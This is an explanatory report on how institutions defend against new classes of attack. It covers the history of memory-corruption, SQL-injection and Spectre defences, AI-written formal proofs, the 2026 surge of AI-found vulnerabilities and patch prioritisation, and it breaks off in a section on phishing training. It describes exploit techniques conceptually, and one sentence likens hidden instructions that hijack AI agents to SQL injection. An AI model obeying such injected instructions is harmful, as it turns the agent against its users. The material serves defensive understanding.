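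Wallach and colleagues' data lend some support to the idea that prey have a broad sense of danger. They found no sign that relatedness or hunting style affected wariness, although their estimates were too uncertain to rule out an effect. Heavier prey species in their sample, which these predators are probably more likely to hunt, reacted more strongly. This was equally true for native and introduced predators. If prey can judge how dangerous an animal is without knowing what it is, they have a defence that doesn't depend on past experience of that species.

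### What could apply to institutions

The bettongs show why how alert defenders look is a poor measure of a defence. A bank could teach its staff about cloned voices, see them spot more fakes in tests, and still lose as much money as before, if the criminals were skilled enough or the staff had no safe way to stop a payment. The bank would have to measure its losses to know whether the training had worked. Alertness can also do harm, since people who expect deception may start to reject honest messages.

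The arithmetic of decline is the same for any reserve that shrinks by a steady share, whether of animals or money. An institution that can't yet stop a new kind of attack can therefore gain time by reducing the loss from each successful one. It could, for example, limit the size of transfers before anyone understands how the attack works. The bettong releases also suggest that reducing the number of attackers may help more than preparing the defenders. If so, delaying most criminals' access to a capability would help more than only warning defenders about it. The comparison is loose, however, because a software company could use a warning to fix a flaw, and the bettongs had no comparable warning.

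Unused defences probably decay in institutions too. A rule that delays every large payment annoys customers daily and may not stop a fraud for years, so managers will be tempted to relax it. Many companies already hire people to attack their systems, which is roughly equivalent to controlled exposure. The biology suggests that companies should vary these attacks and gradually make them harder, and that obviously fake drills will teach little.

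Estimates of how fast prey respond to a new predator don't apply to institutions, because institutions don't change through inheritance and attackers learn from a defence much faster than predators do. Moseby and colleagues note that poisoning campaigns can favour cats and foxes that are harder to poison, but this adjustment also takes generations.

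## How long it took to defend against whole classes of software attack

A browser maker can fix a single flaw within days, but blocking attacks on every flaw of the same kind takes much longer, and defenders have not yet done it for most exploit classes. In the queue model, a patch removes one tactic from the queue, while a defence against a whole class raises g, the share of new tactics that existing defences already stop. If AI invents a new class of attack, the history of earlier classes is the best guide to how long defenders will need.

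Three dates matter for each class of attack: when somebody first described it in public, when somebody first built a general defence, and when most systems came with that defence switched on.

### Memory corruption

Programs written in C or C++ don't automatically check whether data fits into the space reserved for it. The Morris worm of 1988 exploited this in a Unix service called fingerd, which reserved 512 bytes for each request. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra bytes overwrote the return address, the location where a program continues after its current task. The program then ran instructions hidden in the request.

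*Memory Errors* (van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, 2012) reports that a US computer security panel had publicly discussed errors of this kind in 1972. After the worm, a new organisation, CERT/CC, began collecting reports of flaws and passing them to software makers, who still fixed flaws one at a time and could take years to release a patch.

Programmers began working on general defences against buffer overflows only once many people understood the attack. Threatpost's *Decades On, Buffer Overflows Still the Target* reports that somebody published an exploit for Linux in December 1995, and a month later people were still asking how it worked. In November 1996 a writer using the name Aleph One explained the technique step by step in "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit". Within 15 months, programmers had built two general defences.

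Crispin Cowan and colleagues presented StackGuard, a defense against buffer overflows, in January 1998. It puts a hard-to-guess value called a canary next to the return address and checks it before the program uses the address. An overflow that runs from the buffer to the return address overwrites the canary on the way. The designers assumed that attackers could reach the address only by writing through the canary, but attackers soon learned to corrupt a pointer and use it to change the address directly. An improved version became part of GCC, the most widely used free compiler, in 2006, eight years after the original.

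In June 1997 the programmer Alexander Peslyak, known as Solar Designer, had tried another approach, a Linux patch that stopped the processor from running instructions stored on the stack, the area of memory that holds return addresses and some buffers. The patch was designed to stop attackers who supplied their own code. A few months later Peslyak himself described how to get around it by pointing the return address at useful functions already in memory. Microsoft added a broader version of the defence to Windows XP in August 2004. Peslyak's patch had appeared less than a year after Aleph One's article, but the defence took another seven years to reach most PCs.

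*Control-Flow Hijacking*, a research summary, credits non-executable memory with "eradicating" one kind of attack, the injection of new code. Browsers are a partial exception because they generate code while running and need some memory that is both writable and executable, at least briefly.

To reuse existing code, an attacker has to know where it is. In July 2001 the PaX project, which hardened Linux, began loading program libraries at random addresses. Windows adopted address randomisation with Vista in January 2007. The defence works only if attackers can neither guess nor learn the layout. If a library can start at any of 2^k positions, and the program keeps the same layout after each failed attempt, an attacker needs about

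2^k / 2

guesses on average. The 32-bit systems of the time often had k = 16, or about 33,000 guesses. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues broke into a web server this way in under four minutes on average. With k = 28, a common value on 64-bit Linux, the average is 134 million guesses, which would take about ten days at the same speed and cause an enormous number of crashes. Attackers therefore turned to flaws that leak an address. One is often enough, because everything else in the library sits at a fixed distance from it.

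Shacham also generalised code reuse in 2007, showing that an attacker could chain together tiny fragments of a program's own code, each ending in a return instruction, to carry out practically any computation. By then, most new PCs had non-executable memory, which stops injected code from running, but this attack didn't need to inject any. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) concluded that attackers could defeat every protection then in use. Contestants at hacking competitions had broken into Google Chrome four times in 2012.

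Stronger defences existed, but few developers used them. Szekeres and colleagues blame slower programs, incompatibility with older software and incomplete protection. In 2005, researchers proposed control-flow integrity, which checks that a program jumps only to places its source code allows. Intel began selling processors with such checks in 2020. These processors keep a second, protected copy of each return address and stop the program if the two differ. A tool called StackShield had done much the same in software in 1999, 21 years earlier. Linux did not support Intel's version for ordinary programs until 2023.

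Even perfect control-flow checks leave data open to attack. If a variable records whether a user is an administrator, an attacker can change it from "no" to "yes" without redirecting the program. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026) argue in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* that this cycle of defence and bypass continues partly because many defences fail when their assumptions change.

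### Preventing the flaws

All these defences leave the flaw in the program and are meant to make it useless to attackers. A memory-safe language stops programmers from creating most such flaws. Safe languages are older than the Morris worm, but in 2013 Szekeres and colleagues considered it unrealistic to rewrite everything in them. Programmers had already written billions of lines of C and C++, and operating systems need direct control of memory. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, offers that control and does most of its safety checks before the program runs, so they slow it down only a little.

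Google's Android team used Rust and other memory-safe languages mainly for new code. Google (2022) reported that about 21% of new low-level code in Android 13 was in Rust, and that nobody had yet found a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's 1.5 million lines of Rust. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share was below 20% for the first time in 2025.

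The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't fall mainly because other kinds of flaw became more common.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 for Rust. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, and Google caught that flaw before release. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. But even if they had missed 99 out of every 100 flaws, Rust would have only 20 per million lines. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't fully check, and the one flaw was in one of these blocks.

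Android's experience shows that a large organisation can greatly reduce the oldest class of software flaw within six years without rewriting all its code. But the effort did not begin until 2019, 31 years after the worm.

### SQL injection and Spectre

Memory corruption took so long to defend against partly because the early defences were incomplete, but SQL injection spread for years even though a complete defence existed from the start. Many websites search a database by pasting a visitor's text into a command written in a language called SQL. If the visitor types a piece of SQL, the database may run it and return other people's records. Jeff Forristal described this attack publicly in the hacker magazine Phrack in December 1998.

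Programmers could already use prepared statements, which send the database a command with blanks and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data. But no central supplier could install this fix for everyone, so programmers had to change every unsafe query on every website. Many tools and tutorials also still used the unsafe method. Until December 2015, PHP, one of the most popular languages for websites, included a set of database functions that didn't support prepared statements.

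Thieves used SQL injection to steal data on more than 130 million payment cards from Heartland Payment Systems and other companies in the late 2000s. In 2023 a criminal group used it against MOVEit, a file-transfer product, and took data from more than 2,000 organisations. The following year, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA were still urging software makers to eliminate this class of flaw. Web frameworks that use prepared statements by default have probably helped more than warnings, because they also protect code written by programmers who have never heard of SQL injection.

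Hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent exploit a similar confusion between commands and data. Prepared statements don't solve that problem, because a language model reads its instructions and a web page's contents as a single stream of text.

Defending against Spectre was almost the reverse of defending against SQL injection, because a few large companies could update most of the world's computers but had no complete fix. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts that work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can cause the processor to use secret data during this discarded work, then work out the secret from how quickly the processor retrieves other data.

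Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre in June 2017, and the companies prepared defences in secret for seven months. They planned to announce Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown, on January 9, 2018, but had to announce them six days early after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and began guessing the reason. Some smaller operating-system projects, including OpenBSD, had received no warning. Within three weeks, Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it was making computers restart unexpectedly.

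The notice gave large companies time to prepare a first round of software defences, but redesigning a processor takes years. One of those defences, Google's retpoline, replaced risky jumps with return instructions, on the assumption that attackers could not exploit the processor's guesses about returns. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that attackers could exploit those guesses on several generations of Intel and AMD processors. Chrome's broader defence is to keep different websites in separate processes, so a malicious page that can read its own process's memory has access to little worth stealing. Confirmed criminal use of Spectre has been very rare, perhaps because attackers have easier options.

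| Attack class | First public description | First general defence | On by default in most systems | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected code | 1972 | 1997 | From 2004 | Mostly stopped |
| Code reuse | 1997 | 2001 | From 2007 | Harder, still possible |
| SQL injection | 1998 | Before 1998 | Only in newer web frameworks | Avoidable, still common |
| Spectre | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | Partly blocked |

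Spectre's row looks best because the public dates leave out months of secret work and a handful of companies controlled the updates. The table also has a selection problem, because people remember the classes that caused trouble for decades. Format string attacks, which exploit the templates C programs use to print text, became popular around 2000. Van der Veen and colleagues describe them as easy to spot and often trivial to fix, and compilers and system libraries now block many of them.

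### Whether the supply of flaws runs down

Firefox's Bobby Holley argues that software flaws are finite. If so, software should become safer as people search it for flaws, even without a defence against a whole class of attack. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found little sign of this. Its data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years.

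In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied OpenBSD, whose developers were unusually careful about security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the versions that had introduced them. Of these, 87 were present in the first version studied, from May 1998. People found 51 of those 87 in the first three years and only 21 in the last three. The old code was getting safer, but slowly. The median flaw in the 1998 version survived for at least another 2.6 years, and longer if some flaws remained undiscovered when the study ended.

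A falling number of reports could also mean that people were searching less. Roughly,

reports per year = r × N

where N is the number of flaws left and r is the share that searchers find each year. Ozment and Schechter could not measure r, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched or how skilled they were. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that at Mozilla the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, which suggests that such counts partly track effort.

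Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and people find 2% of the remainder each year. After ten years, 817 flaws are left, though the program seems to be getting safer because reports fall from 20 in the first year to about 16 in the eleventh. If a new tool can find 30% of the remaining flaws in a year, reports jump to 245 even though no new flaws have been added.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, found that OpenBSD became less vulnerable between 1998 and 2020, and Firefox between 2011 and 2020. Yet in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Fourteen were of high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Some of these flaws may have been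 introduced recently, but finding so many so quickly suggests that earlier searches had exhausted only what people could find with the tools they had.

Shi and colleagues also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that flaws run out. People searching old code do deplete its flaws, but slowly, and new code brings new ones. Android's figures fell so far because Google changed how its engineers wrote new code.

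### Proofs instead of searches

A mathematical proof can show that software has no flaws of the kinds the proof covers, which a search for flaws can't do. The best-known example before AI was seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Few software projects could put in the work of writing 23 lines of proof for every line of code.

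In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in security proofs, published proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that standard defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs.

The teams began with existing fuzz tests for these libraries. A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but it can never try all of the roughly 10^240 possible inputs that are 100 bytes long. The teams turned each test into a precise statement about the compiled program, covering every input under 64 MB. Claude proved the statements for 239 tests but could not prove some others, and the program Rocq checked each step of the proofs. This checking makes it much safer to rely on a model that sometimes produces false statements because, as Kleppmann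 (2025) explains in *Prediction*, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

A program can't be proved free of a bug it has, so Claude also patched the bugs it found. It found hundreds, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and the work took a few weeks.

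Each proof shows that, for any input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs assume the program runs one thread at a time on a RISC-V processor, with all its code in a single file, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. Each proof covers only the parts of the library that the test reaches.

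These conditions exclude most ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run the libraries on other processors and load shared code separately (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version, so users don't benefit until they install that version.

The comparison with seL4 overstates the progress somewhat, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is more than showing that it won't crash. A calculator that answers 5 to 2 + 2 could pass a no-crash proof. Such a proof also wouldn't rule out SQL injection or Spectre, because a database can return records to an attacker without crashing, and Spectre leaks secrets through timing. In the same project, Claude did prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression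 method, follows its published standard, which is closer to what the seL4 team did.

Other groups have used AI to write proofs about compiled programs. Leip's team at the security firm Zellic, working with V12, proved properties of a complete program for x86, the usual processor type in PCs and servers, though only for one processor model and under several other assumptions. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AlphaProof Code* how Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the unmodified code behind the Signal messaging app. No-crash proofs leave out some of these properties, such as keeping past messages secret even if an attacker later steals a key.

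Proofs could cut the time needed to devise a class-level defence for old C code from decades to weeks, and they hold even if attackers get better tools. But people still have to choose what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines but rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the checker takes as given. Attackers got past StackGuard, address randomisation and retpoline by finding cases the designers' assumptions did not cover, so those 26,000 lines deserve the closest human review.

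## How organisations have coped since AI began finding software flaws in bulk

Microsoft fixed about 100 security flaws in a typical month until June 2026. In October it fixed 1,415, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an analysis from Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos. The rise began soon after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April. It is the clearest evidence so far of how fast institutions respond when AI multiplies their work.

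The flood of AI-found flaws tests organisations' speed more than their ingenuity. The journalist Martin Hinton (2026) notes in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that AI models have found known types of flaw more efficiently, but no new class of flaw. In the queue model, far more items are arriving, but defenders already know how to deal with each one.

### Patching before Mythos

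Organisations were falling behind before AI began finding software flaws in bulk. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks time-to-exploit, the time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw. The figure is negative when the attack comes first. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven by 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

The average covers only flaws that somebody attacked, and a few very early attacks can pull it down a long way. Suppose attackers use ten flaws, three of them 40 days before the fix and the other seven a week after it. The average is

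(3 × −40 + 7 × 7) / 10 ≈ −7 days

even though most of the attacks came after the fix. Faster patching would help with those seven. It can't prevent the other three and may not even end them, because an intruder who is already inside can stay there. When Citrix released fixes in September 2026 for two NetScaler flaws that attackers were already using, Mandiant's Charles Carmakal told customers to look for intruders before they patched, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

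The telecoms company Verizon tracks, in its annual report on data breaches, how organisations fix the flaws in the KEV catalogue, the US agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2025 the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

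Verizon's data end in October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview, so the boom in flaws found by AI can't explain the decline. Kutscher adds that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

Growing workloads explain it better. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11. Qualys, the security firm that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, counts instances, each of which is one KEV flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives the totals and the share still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. The other figures in this table are calculated from these.

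| Millions of instances | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 296 | 527 | +78% |
| Closed by day 28 | about 216 | about 343 | +59% |
| Still open at day 28 | about 80 | 184 | +130% |

Although defenders closed far more instances of software flaws than the year before, their backlog more than doubled. They patched 30% more instances before CISA listed the flaw, but the share they patched that early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

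Abbasi reports that the median time from detecting an instance of a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. Verizon's figure is 43 days, probably because it counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation's last affected machine has the update. A company might update 90 of its 100 laptops within a week but take two months to track down the other ten, and an attacker could get in through any one of those.

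Verizon suggests the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit set by human review, approvals and scheduled maintenance. But one bad year is weak evidence for a fixed limit, since the share of instances still open at day 28 fell from about 45% in 2022 to 27% in 2024 before rising to 35%. Qualys also sells tools for automated patching, so it has a reason to stress the limits of manual work. Its totals may have grown partly because it monitors more machines.

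### Twice as many flaws

Each publicly listed software flaw receives a CVE number. Researchers and software makers published 5,045 CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In September, experts projected 96,000 for the whole year. The count passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*).

Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that another 1,093 fixes in November brought the year's total to more than 5,100. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier.

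These numbers largely measure work that defenders have already done. Microsoft credits AI with helping it fix flaws as well as find them. A company that increases its monthly fixes more than tenfold within half a year has adapted fast. But every fix creates work for the customers who have to install it.

The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system that runs most servers, can't expand like Microsoft. Each release used to fix roughly 500 CVEs. Version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, and the next seemed likely to pass 2,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters*. AI tools were searching 40 million lines of code, including obscure drivers that people rarely reread. They reported some real flaws, some trivial ones and some that did not exist.

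"We are completely overwhelmed," wrote Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the Linux kernel's networking code. He estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches he had handled in one cycle were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications driven by AI, which means at least 200 patches took up reviewers' time for little gain in security. AI had made it easier to report flaws and propose fixes, but a person still had to decide whether each flaw was real and each fix was safe.

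Anthropic's disclosures suggest a similar bottleneck. In May the company said Claude had made 23,019 findings, and it opened a public ledger with 1,611 entries. The ledger had not grown when the security firm VulnCheck checked it in the summer. Only 126 entries had become published CVEs, and more than 150 had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Anthropic may have neglected the ledger, or maintainers may not have had time to fix what Claude found. Either way, finding flaws had become much faster than getting fixes published.

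### How AI-found flaws differ

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares flaws that AI probably discovered with all others. Half of the AI-found flaws could let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives Google's risk ratings for the two groups.

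| Google's rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

AI found fewer trivial flaws and more moderately severe ones, but apparently not a larger share of the most dangerous ones. Google thinks the difference largely reflects how people use the tools, because research teams point AI agents at important systems instead of scanning everything. The comparison is also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

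Attackers have already exploited at least one flaw found by AI. An AI research agent called Hacktron discovered it in BeyondTrust software that companies use to manage machines remotely. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Mascellino reports that Google treats such cases as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

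### Whether attackers kept pace

In the first half of 2026, the number of new CVEs was 49% higher than a year earlier, while additions to the KEV catalogue grew only 13%, according to Cisco Talos (2026). VulnCheck, which keeps a broader list of exploited flaws, found a similar gap. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) shows that both of Talos's figures had risen steeply by the end of September.

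| Source | Period and comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | January to June, on a year earlier | +49% | +13% |
| VulnCheck | January to June, on the previous six months | +45% | +10% |
| Rosendahl | January to September, on a year earlier | +105% | +37% |

Rosendahl concludes that "discovery isn't exploitation", and the table supports this, but it also shows growth in KEV additions accelerating. If additions in 2025 were spread evenly over the year, growth of 13% after six months and 37% after nine implies that third-quarter additions were about 85% higher than a year earlier. The new models had barely arrived during the first half, when growth was mild.

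The KEV catalogue is also a poor measure of harm. It counts each flaw once, whether attackers use it against five companies or 5,000. CISA adds a flaw only once it has evidence of an attack, so some flaws published this autumn may join the list much later. Verizon's next report should be more informative because it counts breaches.

According to Google's data, attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. The other flaws, which already had a fix, rose from about 2.5 a month to seven and account for 60% of the increase.

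Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI to study published fixes than to search for new flaws. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, makes the same point about Microsoft, whose November release fixed only one flaw already under attack. He argues that AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software. The GLM 5.3 experiment on Firefox showed how cheaply this can be done. Zero-days may be becoming more common, though. Google counted 22 in August, twice the year's monthly average.

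Estimates of how quickly attackers move vary widely. VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's sample evidently includes many older flaws that attackers began exploiting late, since fewer than half of its 495 cases were known to be exploited within a month of publication. Both findings are worrying for an organisation that takes 43 days to finish patching, Rapid7's much more so.

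AI's role remains uncertain. Rapid7 saw signs of AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The true share could be higher, because an attacker who used AI to study a patch on their own computer would leave no trace of that on the victim's network.

### Whether the wave has peaked

On November 9 The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Microsoft's November release was also smaller than October's. One reason to expect a decline, according to Dontje, is that AI is working through decades of old code and will eventually run out of it. Meanwhile, developers can use the same models to check new code before releasing it.

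Talos cites format string flaws as a precedent. Discoveries of these flaws rose from 2000 to 2005 and then fell. The rise in discoveries by AI might be shorter, because AI can search much faster than people could then. But format string flaws follow one simple pattern, while AI is looking for every known kind of flaw. Each stronger model may also find flaws that the last one missed, as Mythos Preview did when it searched Firefox after Opus 4.6.

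Five days after the report about Torvalds, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, predicted the opposite. Hendrix and Faler quote him as expecting a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months and warning that "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure". Clinton has probably seen models that Torvalds hasn't, but he also works for a company that sells such models. One month's fall at Microsoft isn't enough to show which of them is right, especially as 1,093 fixes would have been a record at any time before October.

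### Breaking things by fixing them

Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. A network fault at the FAA caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Some press reports suggested that the rush to patch software was causing failures.

The US director of national intelligence attributed one outage, at the NSA, to patching flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up* (2026). Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Large systems fail fairly often for ordinary reasons, so five outages in a week are weak evidence of a common cause.

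The general worry is reasonable all the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fix has a one in 2,000 chance of breaking something important. The chance of at least one serious failure in a month with n fixes is

1 − (1 − 1/2000)^n

The monthly risk of a serious failure is about 5% with 100 fixes and about 51% with 1,415. An organisation that installed everything without extra testing would go from a serious failure about every year and a half to one every couple of months. Testing each fix lowers the risk, but the delay gives attackers time they can use to study the same fix.

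Organisations with enough money can hire people to test and install patches. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found, which a town council can't afford to do. Even well-staffed teams tire, and Talos urged security teams in *The internet needs a nap (and you do, too)* (Largent, 2026) to put their own stability ahead of reactive patching.

### Which flaws to fix first

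No organisation can install 100,000 fixes, or needs to. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs that by November 10 some 95,000 flaws had received CVE numbers in 2026, while CISA had added only 217, about one for every 440, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). Patching helps mainly when organisations fix those few flaws before attackers exploit them.

Many organisations decide which flaws to fix first by severity. The usual measure, CVSS, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how much damage it could do and how easy it would be to exploit. The rating gives little indication of whether attackers will use the flaw. Another score, EPSS, estimates the chance that they will do so within the next 30 days.

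Cisco Talos compared CVSS and EPSS scores using data from the first half of 2026. About 3,700 flaws had a CVSS score of 9 or more, which most companies would treat as urgent. For 95% of them, EPSS put the chance of exploitation below 5%. Only 32 had a chance of 50% or more, and 25 of those were already in the KEV catalogue.

Imagine a team with time to fix 185 of the 3,700. If it takes them in no particular order, it will on average reach

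32 × 185 / 3,700 = 1.6

of the 32 most likely targets. If it starts with the highest EPSS scores, it will reach all 32 and have time for another 153.

Patching by severity can also miss dangerous flaws that look modest. Microsoft's November release contained 63 critical flaws, but attackers were not known to be using any of them. The one flaw under attack was in Outlook and scored only 6.5. If a user opened a specially made message file, Outlook sent the attacker's server a form of the user's password that the attacker could use to log in. Childs still put it at the top of his list.

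Predictions of exploitation are based on what attackers have done before, which is a weakness against AI-devised tactics. The scores also rise when somebody reports an attack, which partly explains why they agree so well with the KEV catalogue. If an AI found a way to exploit a kind of flaw that attackers had always ignored, EPSS would presumably give it a low score until the first victims appeared. A low score can also go out of date in days now that AI can turn a fix into an attack. Ranking by risk is still much better than ranking by severity, provided that teams check the scores daily and keep some general protection, such as least privilege, against attacks the scores miss.

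A CISA directive, BOD 26-04, now tells US agencies to prioritise updates by risk, and a new column in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue marks flaws for which they must also look for signs of an intrusion. Insurers have been slower to adjust. According to Martin Hinton, their application forms often ask how quickly a company patches critical flaws, and the stated speed became much harder to meet when a single Microsoft release contained 85 of them.

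### The slowest stage

For most software flaws, spreading the defence took longer than noticing the problem, working out the method or devising a fix. AI has helped companies like Microsoft work out methods and devise fixes faster. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. The median KEV flaw took 43 days to fix fully, and organisations had not fully fixed 74% of them. At the end of September 2026, a third of the flaws in Talos's KEV figures had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier, which Rosendahl reads as a sign of unfinished patching.

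The order is different for some defenders. Open-source projects such as the Linux kernel struggle most with the third stage, because too few people can judge whether a proposed fix is sound. Noticing may be the slowest stage when the intruders are spies. Mandiant's median time to detect espionage was 122 days, and some intruders remained on network devices for nearly 400 days, long after most companies had deleted the records that would have shown how they got in.

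CISA now recommends patching a flaw within three days if attackers are already exploiting it and it is either exposed to the public or could do great damage. To meet that standard, the median organisation in Verizon's data would have to work about 14 times as fast as it did in 2025. Browsers that update themselves can come close, but Goettl found that 44% of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in tools for IT management and remote access, or in network-edge devices such as firewalls. Organisations usually have to schedule downtime to patch these.

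## Whether people trained to spot deception recognise new kinds

Organisations can't protect employees from deception with a software patch, so they train them to recognise it, and the training needs to work on messages that no criminal has written yet. In the queue model, people must be able to apply what they learned from one deception to another for training to raise the share of new tactics already covered.

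People trained to spot deception might recognise new kinds by remembering examples. An employee who has seen a fake parcel notice will be wary of the next one, but not necessarily of a fake invoice. People can also learn surface cues, such as bad spelling or a generic greeting, which help against any careless message. Or they can learn how manipulation works. This knowledge should apply to the widest range of new deceptions, because a con artist who invokes a boss's authority, invents a deadline and demands secrecy is using the same pressure whether the story is about a parcel or a takeover.

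AI makes surface cues less useful. For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to write pairs of office emails, one honest and one phishing, with the same subject and tone. They tracked six cues that awareness courses often teach, including links, attachments, urgent language and outside senders. Because these cues can also appear in honest office email, the team made some honest messages look suspicious and some phishing messages look clean. People edited the results, and the collection doesn't show how often criminals write this well. It does show that when the spelling is perfect, readers have to judge mainly by whether the request makes sense. For example, an IT department has no reason to ask about payroll.

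Better-made phishing emails fool more people. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, rated 19 fake emails by how many visible mistakes they contained and how well their story fitted the recipients' work. Staff clicked on 7% of the emails rated easy to spot and 15% of those rated hard to spot. The hard emails had both fewer mistakes and more plausible stories, so the experiment doesn't show how much each mattered. An attacker could use a language model to improve both.

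### Trials inside organisations

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses one of the most careful trials of phishing training. In 2023 UC San Diego Health sent 19,789 employees, randomly divided into five groups, a fake phishing email in each of eight months, using ten different emails in all. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either general or about that particular email, and either static or interactive. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

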